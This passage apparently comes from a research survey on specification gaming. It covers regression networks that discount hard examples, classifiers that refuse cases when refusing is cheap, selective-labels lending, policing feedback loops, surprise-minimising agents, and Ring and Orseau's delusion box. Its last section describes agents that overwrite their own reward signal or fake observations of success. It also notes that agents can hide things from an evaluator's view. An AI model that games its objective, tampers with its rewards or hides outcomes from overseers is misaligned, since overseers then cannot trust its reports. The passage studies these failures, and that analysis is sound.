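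They describe such a network as "faithfully optimizing an objective that is intrinsically ill-conditioned". This is close to specification gaming as defined here, because neglecting hard examples can give the best attainable score when the network has too little capacity or the regularisation is badly chosen. Whether it defeats the intended objective depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted a cautious forecast that shows where it is unreliable, a high variance on a hard example is useful. In ObjectSlide, the designers wanted a model of how objects interact, and the network gave less weight to the examples that showed those interactions.

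The network outputs a high variance for the examples it has discounted, so the neglect is visible. A system allowed to decline to answer would give no prediction for them. But someone who interprets the high variance as noise inherent in the data may wrongly conclude that nothing more can be learned from those examples.

### Keeping the variance away from the mean

β-NLL still lets the predicted variance affect what the network learns. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard. They call a network faithful if adding the variance output leaves its mean predictions no less accurate than those of the same network trained without it.

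The method achieves this with two changes to the training procedure. The first multiplies the gradient for the mean by the variance, which cancels the division and restores the gradient of squared error. The second stops the variance's gradient from reaching any layers that the two outputs share. The part of the network that predicts the mean then gets the same update at every step as it would without the variance output, which proves that the method is faithful. β-NLL with *β* set to 1 makes only the first change, so errors in the variance can still alter the shared layers.

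In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reverse the weighting. They study data in which some values are rare, such as photo collections with few very old people, and argue that the Gaussian loss gives the rare examples the weakest learning signal because their errors tend to be large. Their method gives an example more weight when its predicted variance is high and its value is rare. A stop-gradient prevents the network from lowering its loss on the mean by changing that weight.

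On AgeDB, a set of face photographs, the average error for rare ages fell from 13.4 years to 9.9, while the error for common ages rose from 6.7 to 7.0. The baseline was a network trained on squared error, so the figures do not measure the harm done by the Gaussian loss. Part of the gain came from a separate change to how the network represents similar examples. The weighting has the opposite risk to Kendall and Gal's. If a rare example has a high variance because its label is wrong, the network will try harder to learn the wrong label.

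None of these changes deals with memorisation. The network still learns its variances from errors on the examples it used to fit the mean, and those errors are smaller than the ones it will make on new data. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL and a stop-gradient loss adapted from Stirn and colleagues on inferring a simulator's unknown settings from its output. Networks trained with either loss were still overconfident. β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in likelihood to cross-fitting, which learns the variance from errors on data not used to fit the mean.

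### Estimating the variance after training

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, learn to predict the mean and the variance in separate steps. They first train a network to predict the mean, using the same fixed variance for every example, and then freeze it. Next they run held-out data through the frozen network and fit a small model that predicts the variance from the network's internal activity. This second step still uses the Gaussian loss, but the mean can no longer change, so a high variance cannot reduce an example's influence on the predicted mean.

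The small model uses the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one, because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information that matters only for the noise. For example, if one input determines the mean and another determines the spread, the last layer may contain no information about the second input. Jordahn and colleagues fit one simple variance model to each layer and average the resulting distributions.

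Jordahn and colleagues compared their method with the ordinary Gaussian loss, β-NLL, the faithful method and others on 13 tasks, which covered ten properties of molecules, the ages of people in photographs and two tabular datasets. Their method had the best test likelihood on ten tasks, and β-NLL had the best on the other three. The comparison was fairly generous to the older methods, because their variances were rescaled using the held-out data. Without that rescaling, their variances shrank almost to zero and their likelihoods were extremely poor.

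On one molecular task, the method beat the rescaled alternatives with only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2 percent of the training set's size. It also worked on two large chemistry models, each trained on at least 100 million molecules, for which training a new network with both outputs would have been too expensive. Fitting the variances for these models took 10,000 held-out examples and did not change their predictions.

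Jordahn and colleagues did not see the neglect that Seitzer and colleagues described. On the age photographs, for instance, the average error was 4.86 years with the ordinary Gaussian loss and 4.88 with the fixed-variance loss. They suggest that earlier researchers may have stopped training when the likelihood on held-out data was best, before the mean had finished improving. They trained their own networks until the mean stopped improving.

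This might explain some of the earlier results, but not the sine wave, where ten million updates were not enough. The tests also differed in what they could detect, because average absolute error over a whole test set changes little when a network neglects a small group of examples, such as the important ones in ObjectSlide. The neglect therefore seems to depend on the data and the network, and an average alone may not reveal it.

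Jordahn and colleagues' central idea, fitting the variance on held-out data with the mean frozen, dates back to the first of these networks. Nix and Weigend did this in the second of their three training phases. Jordahn and colleagues leave out the third phase, which trained the mean and variance together.

Their variance still includes every kind of error that the frozen network makes on new data. A high variance may mean that the example is noisy or that the network never learned it. Even with held-out data, telling these apart requires repeated measurements or some other knowledge of the noise.

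## Classifiers and lenders that never see the cases they refuse

A regression network that discounts a hard example still makes a prediction for it, which anyone can compare with the true value. Some classifiers, which sort cases into categories, can decline to answer. The score then leaves out any mistakes they would have made on those cases, and refusing carries no penalty unless the designers add one. A lender's refusals remove even more information, because nobody learns whether the people refused a loan would have repaid it.

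### The price of a refusal

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best use of such an option, which is to abstain when the expected penalty for the best available answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when the probability of its most likely category is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.2 penalty for abstaining, where a classifier choosing between two categories must be more than 80 percent sure of one of them before it answers.

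Suppose a classifier is given 100 cases, with a 0.02 chance of error on each of 70 and a 0.4 chance on each of the other 30. The penalty is 1 for each error and 0.1 for each refusal. The 30 hard cases add an expected penalty of 12 if the classifier answers them and 3 if it refuses them. The 70 easy cases add 1.4 if it answers them and 7 if it refuses them, so it should refuse only the hard cases.

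| What the classifier does | Cost at a price of 0.5 | Cost at a price of 0.1 | Cost at a price of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every case | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Refuses the 30 hard cases | 16.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Refuses every case | 50 | 10 | 0 |

If refusing a case carries no penalty, the best policy is to refuse everything. The same is true for any penalty below 0.02, because refusing even the easy cases then gives a lower expected loss than classifying them. *Soft (Gaussian CDE) regression models and loss functions* (2012) makes the same point about regression, where a rule that can reject without penalty will always reject. If the penalty reflects a real expense, such as the time a human expert spends on the refused cases, the designers wanted the system to refuse the hard ones.

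Language models have often faced the opposite problem. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so in Chow's terms they penalize a refusal as much as an error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a confidence target of *t* requires a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

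Developers can also set the reward for abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for answering answerable questions correctly and, on unanswerable ones, for abstaining and correctly identifying the missing information. A model that refused every question would miss the reward for correct answers, and a stock refusal would not earn the full reward on unanswerable questions.

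### Limits on how much a classifier may refuse

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, used a quota instead of a price. Their network has one output that gives an answer and another that decides whether to use it. Coverage is the share of cases the network answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. Like the predictor that drops its worst cases, a network could lower this average by answering only the easiest. Geifman and El-Yaniv prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss:

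*λ* × max(0, target coverage − actual coverage)²

They set *λ* to 32. With a target coverage of 0.8, a coverage of 0.7 adds 0.32 to the loss, and refusing every case adds about 20.5.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the error rate fell from 6.79 percent at full coverage to 0.86 percent at 80 percent coverage. The networks met their coverage targets only roughly on new images. One with a target of 95 percent answered 91 percent of them, and one with a target of 70 percent answered 77 percent. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by using held-out images, which did not need labels, to adjust the cut-off for answering.

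They also found that the network could settle on an easy subset of the training data before it had learned useful features. To prevent this, they added a third output that must make a prediction for every training example. This output is not used after training, but it ensures that the refused examples still influence the layers all three outputs share.

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, put a price on refusals during training. Their deep abstaining classifier treats abstention as an extra category. If *a* is the probability it assigns to abstaining and *p* the probability it assigns to the correct category, its loss on one example is

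*L* = (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*) / *p*) + *α* × log(1 / (1 − *a*))

The first term measures the prediction error and shrinks as the classifier abstains more. The second term is a penalty for abstaining, and its size depends on *α*. If *α* is very small, the classifier can abstain on everything "with impunity".

A fixed *α* does not work for long. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that as training continues, the abstention rate goes to 100 percent if the penalty for abstaining is too small. Otherwise it goes to zero, because the network eventually memorises even the wrong labels and no longer gains by abstaining.

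The researchers therefore change *α*, the penalty for abstaining, during training. In their main experiments, the network first trains for 20 passes through the data without abstaining. Then *α* starts low, so that the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, and rises steadily. This stops the network from abstaining on everything, but it can still memorise the labels. The researchers use its accuracy on separate data to decide when to stop training.

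In one test, researchers gave random labels to 10 percent of the training images and marked those images with a smudge. The network learned to abstain on smudged images and rarely abstained on others. Abstaining on the smudged images was useful because their labels were worthless.

The method was less precise when wrong labels had no such mark. On CIFAR-100, the researchers randomised 60 percent of the labels and used the classifier to filter the training set. It removed 77 percent of the images, and only 3 percent of the remaining labels were wrong. These figures imply that it also removed more than two-fifths of the correctly labelled images. A new network trained on the remaining images was still slightly more accurate than one trained on the full set, at 57.2 percent against 55.4 percent.

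### Unequal refusals

A coverage target limits how many cases a classifier refuses, but refusals can still affect groups very differently. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifiers answered fewer cases, but for the groups with the lowest accuracy, it rose less or fell.

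On MultiNLI, a dataset for testing whether a classifier can tell if one sentence follows from another, the classifier was allowed to answer only half the cases instead of all of them. Its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent on the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent on the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, abstaining lowered accuracy on the worst group. This can happen when a classifier relies on a misleading clue and is confident in its wrong answers. Suppose it gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right, but is confident in only 10 of those answers and in 30 of its 60 wrong ones. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy on the group falls from 40 to 25 percent.

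A classifier trained to detect fluid around the lung in medical images may instead learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to drain it. It will then tend to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need treatment. Its average accuracy can improve even while it misses these patients.

When Jones and colleagues trained networks to reduce the loss on whichever group had the highest loss, abstaining improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset, although small gaps remained in two. This method requires group labels during training, which designers do not always have.

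### A lender that stops learning

Jones and colleagues could check the refused cases because their test data had labels for all of them. Lenders have no labels for the applicants they turn down. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a name that *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others. The problem also arises in bail decisions and hiring. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in medicine, where diagnoses exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

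Suppose a lender earns $20 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $80 on each default. It breaks even when 80 percent of borrowers repay, so it uses 80 percent as its cut-off. It makes ten early loans to one group, and six borrowers repay. The lender estimates a repayment rate of 60 percent and stops lending to the group. The true rate is 90 percent, but without new loans the lender gets no data that could correct its estimate.

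If a group's true repayment rate is 90 percent, there is still about a 7 percent chance that seven or fewer of its first ten borrowers will repay, which is enough bad luck to put the estimate below the cut-off. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If a group's true rate is 60 percent but nine of its first ten borrowers repay, the lender keeps lending, and later defaults bring the estimate down.

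The lender's records barely show the mistake. Suppose 1,000 people from the rejected group and 1,000 from another group apply each year, and 95 percent of the second group repay.

| Who gets loans | Recorded default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other group | 5% | $15,000 |
| Both groups | 7.5% | $25,000 |

The lender has a lower default rate because of its mistake, and the $10,000 it could have earned does not appear in its accounts.

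Real lending records have large gaps of this kind. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company made 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of them (16.2 percent) ended in default. The other 337,277 applications have no outcome. Nearly half of all applications came from people with credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model on approved applicants mismeasures how accurate and fair it would be for all applicants.

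More data of the same kind may not help. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that needed 70 percent of borrowers to repay. The bank began by lending only to people above a certain credit score, trained a model on the results and then used the model to choose borrowers. When the starting score was 650 or more, the model's decisions were "essentially useless", however much data the bank collected. The researchers also proved that a lender whose first cut-off is too strict will never find the best policy if its model changes only in response to errors and makes no errors on the people it accepts.

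Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that even one round of retraining on accepted applicants can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would give. In their example, everyone would repay, but the lender accepts only the 10 percent of people with a certain feature. The retrained model treats that feature as strong evidence of repayment because its training data include no repayments by the other 90 percent.

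### Patrols that produce their own records

In predictive policing, software uses past records to decide where to send officers, who then add new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of balls in two colours, each representing one area. Each day a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits, and then goes back into the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

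If the two areas have the same crime rate, each one's eventual share of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give the second area about 52 percent.

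Their remedy is to discard some of the records. After an officer discovers a crime, the program draws a second ball and adds a ball for that crime only if the second ball is of the other colour. Suppose two areas both have a crime rate of 10 percent, but one gets 90 percent of patrols. Over 100 days, officers would discover about nine crimes there and one in the other area. The program keeps 10 percent of the records from the first area and 90 percent from the second, which leaves an average of 0.9 from each. Deleting records this way corrects the bias from uneven patrols, so the records reflect the equal crime rates.

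Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Patrols proportional to drug use would have sent 56.7 percent of officers to the first of two areas, but the model eventually sent them all there. When they filtered its input, it settled near the correct share. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program used by police in Los Angeles, and filtered its input in the same way. Its predictions then varied noisily around the correct share.

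Crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback but did not remove it. The model also assumes that both reported and discovered crimes reflect the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, which might make their remedy fail.

### Lending at random and its cost

A lender can occasionally accept people it would normally refuse, to learn whether they repay. Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy "exploring" if it gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The lender then weights each borrower's result by the inverse of that chance. If it accepts 5 percent of a group, each borrower from that group counts as 20 applicants. This removes the bias from seeing only accepted applicants, although large weights can make the estimates unstable.

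In the worked case, raising the estimate for the rejected group to 80 percent would take about 20 more loans on average. At an acceptance rate of 5 percent, the lender would need 400 applicants to make that many loans. The 20 loans would earn about $200 if the true repayment rate were 90 percent, but lose about $400 if it were 60 percent. The lender can't know in advance which rate is true, and borrowers who default may also suffer.

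Designers can reduce losses from exploration by exploring mostly near the cut-off, where losses are likely to be smaller. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) balances these losses against the expected improvement in the model, and finds a best exploration rate of 11.75 percent in one example. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, found that making 8 percent of decisions at random lowered the score by only about 0.5 percent. Exploration also raises concerns beyond money. Kilbertus and colleagues note that fully random bail decisions would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip.

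Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, analysed a lender that cannot tell its applicants apart. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, its best policy is to be lenient at first and to stop lending for good if the results are poor enough, which also ends its learning. If it cares only about its long-run average profit, it should always keep some chance of lending.

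Valdrighi and colleagues tried to avoid random lending. Their method assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, uses this to set limits on the repayment chances of refused applicants, and trains the model against the worst case within those limits. In a simulation based on credit scores, it came closest of the methods they tested to a model trained with every outcome. But the lender has to know how quickly repayment chances change from one applicant to the next, and it cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone. When they estimated it from data, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random.

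### Whether a side effect counts as gaming

A classifier that refuses everything because refusals are free is gaming its specification if its designers wanted answers. The lender is harder to judge.

If the lender's coded objective is profit, the missing repayments are not unwelcome data, because they would have raised its profit by $10,000. They are missing because the lender's estimate was wrong. The lender failed to learn and gained nothing from losing the data. Ordinary retraining does not reward the model for refusing people either, since it only optimizes the model's fit to the records it is given, not the effect of the model's decisions on future records.

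If the coded objective is a low default rate, the same refusals do improve the score. Lending to the rejected group would raise the rate from 5 to 7.5 percent, so a system that learned to avoid this group would be suppressing unwelcome data. With no target for the number of loans, it would score best by lending only to its safest applicants, much like a classifier that can refuse cases without penalty.

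The answer for policing also depends on the objective. The urn model has no score to maximise, so its runaway feedback is a side effect of how it uses records. But a system rewarded for the number of crimes discovered would score higher by sending every patrol to the area with the 11 percent rate, and it would then collect no data from the other area. In the model, this yields 11 discoveries per 100 visits, compared with about 10.5 if patrols are proportional to crime.

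## Predictors that seek data they can already predict

A classifier can lower its error by refusing hard cases, but it cannot control which cases arrive. A system that can act on its surroundings can also seek out data that are easy to predict, or change its surroundings to make the data easier. Either way, it may miss the data it would have learned most from.

### A coin and a dark room

Information theory measures the surprise of an observation by the probability *p* that the system gave to it beforehand:

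surprise = −log₂ *p*

Surprise in this sense is measured in bits. *Novelty or Surprise?* explains that it always depends on a model, because the model supplies the probability. It may differ from what a person would find surprising.

A system that assigns heads a probability of ½ gets one bit of surprise from every toss of a fair coin, whichever side comes up, so a thousand tosses produce 1,000 bits. A system that assigns darkness a probability of 1 gets no surprise from an unchanging dark room, however many times it looks.

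Learning cannot make the coin as predictable as the dark room. If the system wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.9, its surprise averages 1.74 bits a toss. Learning the true probability of 0.5 cuts the average to 1 bit, and no model can do better because the tosses are random. The system can cut its surprise to zero by leaving the coin for the dark room.

### The dark-room objection

The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms perceive and act so as to minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. Critics object that such an organism would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, which animals generally don't do.

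*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate about the objection between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection confuses two quantities. One is the entropy of the sensations alone, *H*(*s*), which measures how much they vary and is low in a dark room. The other is the average surprise given the creature's model, *H*(*s* | *m*), which can be high in the same room. A creature whose model predicts a rich, changing world will find darkness surprising and leave. Friston counts cave-dwelling animals as creatures whose models predict the dark.

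His reply holds at first. If an animal gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000, its first look at the dark room produces about 10 bits of surprise, ten times as much as a coin toss. But most learning systems revise their probabilities. Suppose this one treats its starting estimate as equivalent to one dark scene in 1,000 past observations. After 1,000 looks at the dark room, another look produces only 1 bit of surprise, and after 9,000 it produces about 0.15. His reply therefore works only if the animal has expectations that time in the room cannot overturn.

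Thornton, the information theorist, also argues that if the theory lets a creature have any expectations whatsoever, the principle fits every behaviour and so explains none of them. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all built to minimise surprise but each assigning probabilities differently. There is a pink blob in the corner of the picture. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges, another does nothing, the third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises the blob as a pink elephant and flees.

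Clark, the philosopher, thinks natural selection would narrow the choice, since robots with useless expectations would not survive. He accepts that a dark room does not attract creatures like us, but says we must then explain how we became such creatures. Friston thinks the same principle explains that too, since he sees evolution as selecting the models with the lowest average free energy.

The dispute resumed in 2020, when Sun and Firestone argued in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger would not drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, because growing hunger is easy to predict. They agreed that a built-in prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would drive it out, but they worried that a theorist could add a prediction like this for any behaviour, and the theory would then rule nothing out.

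Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answered in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms make optimistic predictions, for example that their blood sugar will stay adequate even in a famine, and act to make them come true. They maintain that the theory is testable once someone specifies the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. Sun and Firestone replied in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what the creature wants, so this answer brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace.

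Seth, Millidge and two colleagues offered another defence in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that an agent minimising surprise over the long run must explore now to predict better later. Their mathematics uses expected free energy, a quantity that includes a reward for gaining information. Yet three of the four had also written *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020), which shows that this reward does not follow merely from extending free energy into the future. The extension they consider more natural discourages exploration. They derived another objective that does reward exploration, starting from the gap between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires.

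Friston's reply works for animals if evolution has given them suitable expectations that experience cannot easily erase. With a machine, the problem moves to the designers, who have to choose those expectations by deciding which observations the machine should treat as normal. That comes close to writing down the intended objective.

### Surprise-minimising agents that learned to play Tetris

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that are rewarded only for avoiding surprise. SMiRL stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". At each step the reward is

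*r* = log *p*(*s*)

where *s* is the state the agent has just reached and *p* is its probability under a simple statistical model. The program fits this model to the states seen so far in the current episode, which is one run of the game, and starts again in the next. States that resemble earlier ones therefore earn more. The agent also receives the model's current settings as an input, so it can learn to accept some surprise now in order to reach a situation it can keep repeating.

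With no other reward, the agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff and stayed on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly on the same tasks. In Tetris they built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

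These environments contain no dark room where an agent can avoid surprise by doing nothing. Tetris pieces keep falling at random, so an idle agent soon faces a board it has never seen. Clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same, so the agent can hold off unwelcome data only by playing well. Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable, and they acknowledge that in a static one, SMiRL may find a trivial way to keep surprise low.

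They measured each environment's instability by training a novelty-seeking agent and a SMiRL agent in it and comparing the entropy of the states each visited with that of the states a random agent visited. In an unstable environment, entropy is already high, so seeking novelty adds little while SMiRL can remove a lot, and the sum of the two differences is negative.

| Environment | Novelty-seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
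|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, which lack the clear negative gap seen in Tetris and Doom. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested a surprise-minimiser in an unchanging maze, where it stood still and did not look for the goal. In a second game, where butterflies moved at random, it caught them, because a caught butterfly stops moving.

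SMiRL also had trouble finding calm places when it had to go through surprising ones first. In the game HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, which can escape to a safe room through doors that change position in every episode. The agent did not explore enough to reach the safe room until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new states. It then learned to search for the doors, which brought more surprise at first but much less later.

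One test supports the view that the agent's expectations determine its goal. Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's model with a picture of a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture, even though the reward formula was unchanged. They also note that including or excluding parts of what the agent observes changes how much surprise it encounters, so a designer who leaves out the wrong part could create a dark room by accident.

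### Changing whom or what to predict

A predictor can affect its data even without a body. For example, a news service might score its recommendation program on how accurately the program predicts users' clicks. The program can improve its score by learning about its users, but also by showing articles that drive away people with unpredictable tastes or make the remaining users' interests more uniform. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will exploit such effects.

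An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's score, and hidden if the training method would still not lead the system to learn that behaviour. Ordinary training often hides the incentive to change the data, because each update depends only on the error on the current examples, not on how the system's outputs affect its future users.

In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Honest predictions then have an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 a round. If the program always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the first falls to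 zero. Its total error is therefore lower, even though it predicts the second number less accurately.

Learners trained by gradient descent passed this test almost every time, because raising the second prediction only adds to the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets an easier task and a lower error, so the outer loop copies it. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss was the same as before. GenProg's search spread bad variants in much the same way.

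In a second test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. An agent meant to maximize only its score in the current round should defect, and ordinary training produced agents that did. Agents trained with the outer loop often cooperated, which showed that their training rewarded effects on the future.

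A system can fail the test even without the outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. An agent that mostly repeats its last move usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −½. Its value estimates can therefore credit the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

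An outer loop could also change the lending model's incentives. If a bank ran 20 versions of the model and kept copying those with the lowest default rates, it would reward them for refusing applicants, which ordinary retraining does not do.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users an article on a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. These effects were built in, so some change in the users was inevitable. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the program accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in programs with accuracy above 60 percent. Below that level, population-based training produced less change than ordinary training.

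The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts a larger error now to make the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop selects less strongly for this behaviour. Swapping reduced bad behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although in one setting with a small population, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation, which is more realistic than the other settings, so the remedy remains unproven where designers would most need it.

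*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes checking a recommender before release. Designers train a model of users on past records, use it to estimate how a new recommender would change their preferences, and penalise changes outside a range they consider safe. They could base that range on how people's preferences would have changed without the recommender. The method worked in simulations, but it requires designers to say which changes are acceptable. Krueger and colleagues wanted to avoid that requirement by removing the incentive to change preferences, without giving the system a new incentive to keep them fixed.

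### Rewarding surprise instead

If minimising surprise can trap an agent in a dark room, an obvious fix is to reward surprise instead. Hugessen and colleagues tested both rewards in the same games. The surprise-maximising agent explored the maze and found the goal, but it avoided the butterflies because catching them would have made the scene more predictable. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's idealised prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents differ in a similar way in theory.

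A novelty reward led to a stranger result in Pokémon Red, a video game in which players travel between towns, collecting and training creatures. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game. To encourage exploration, his program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen. Whenever the current screen was different enough from all of them, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

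The agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors, then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers and characters walking about. Their movements kept producing screens that the program counted as new, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town.

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an agent that gets stuck watching a screen of random static. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that agents be rewarded for prediction errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to confusing uncertainty that more data would reduce with randomness that data cannot remove. For example, an agent rewarded for surprise keeps receiving one bit of reward per toss of a fair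 coin, even after it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

Schmidhuber's own early remedy was to reward the system for reducing its prediction error over time. The system that wrongly gave heads a probability of 0.9 would receive a reward while its average surprise fell from 1.74 bits to 1, and nothing after that. It would also receive nothing in a fully predictable dark room. Progress is hard to measure, however, because an agent has to distinguish a real improvement in its model from a lucky run of easy observations.

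Whidden used a simpler fix, raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn a reward. The animations then stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent given a list of objects instead of raw pixels would not have got stuck watching the flowers, but might have found another source of endless novelty in the list.

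## Agents that block their own sensors or the evaluator's view

An agent can avoid surprising data by staying in a dark room or, anywhere else, by covering its camera. An agent that controls what reaches its sensors can raise its score without improving anything in the world. A similar problem arises when an agent controls what its evaluator can see.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined an agent whose observations all pass through a "delusion box". At each step, the agent sends an action to the outside world and a program to the box. The program can change the world's observation in any way before the agent receives it. The box passes observations on unchanged until the agent intervenes.

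The paper describes four agents that plan in the same way. Each starts with a probability for every possible world, discards the worlds that its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The agents differ in how they are scored and how they weigh future scores.

| Agent | What raises its score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
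| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal as achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Lets the world's observations through |

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1. Suppose the agent assigns probability *P* to having a box, and expects an average reward of *r* if it has one but leaves it alone. Trying to use the box then has an expected reward of at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), because the reward cannot exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if *P* exceeds 1 / (2 − *r*), and may use it at lower values.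 This threshold is about 0.67 when *r* is 0.5, and about 0.91 when *r* is 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose the box can fake success with three observations, while achieving the goal takes ten steps. Faking success then scores 1/8, compared with 1/1,024 for achieving the goal. Trying to use the box has the higher expected score even if the agent thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the box exists.

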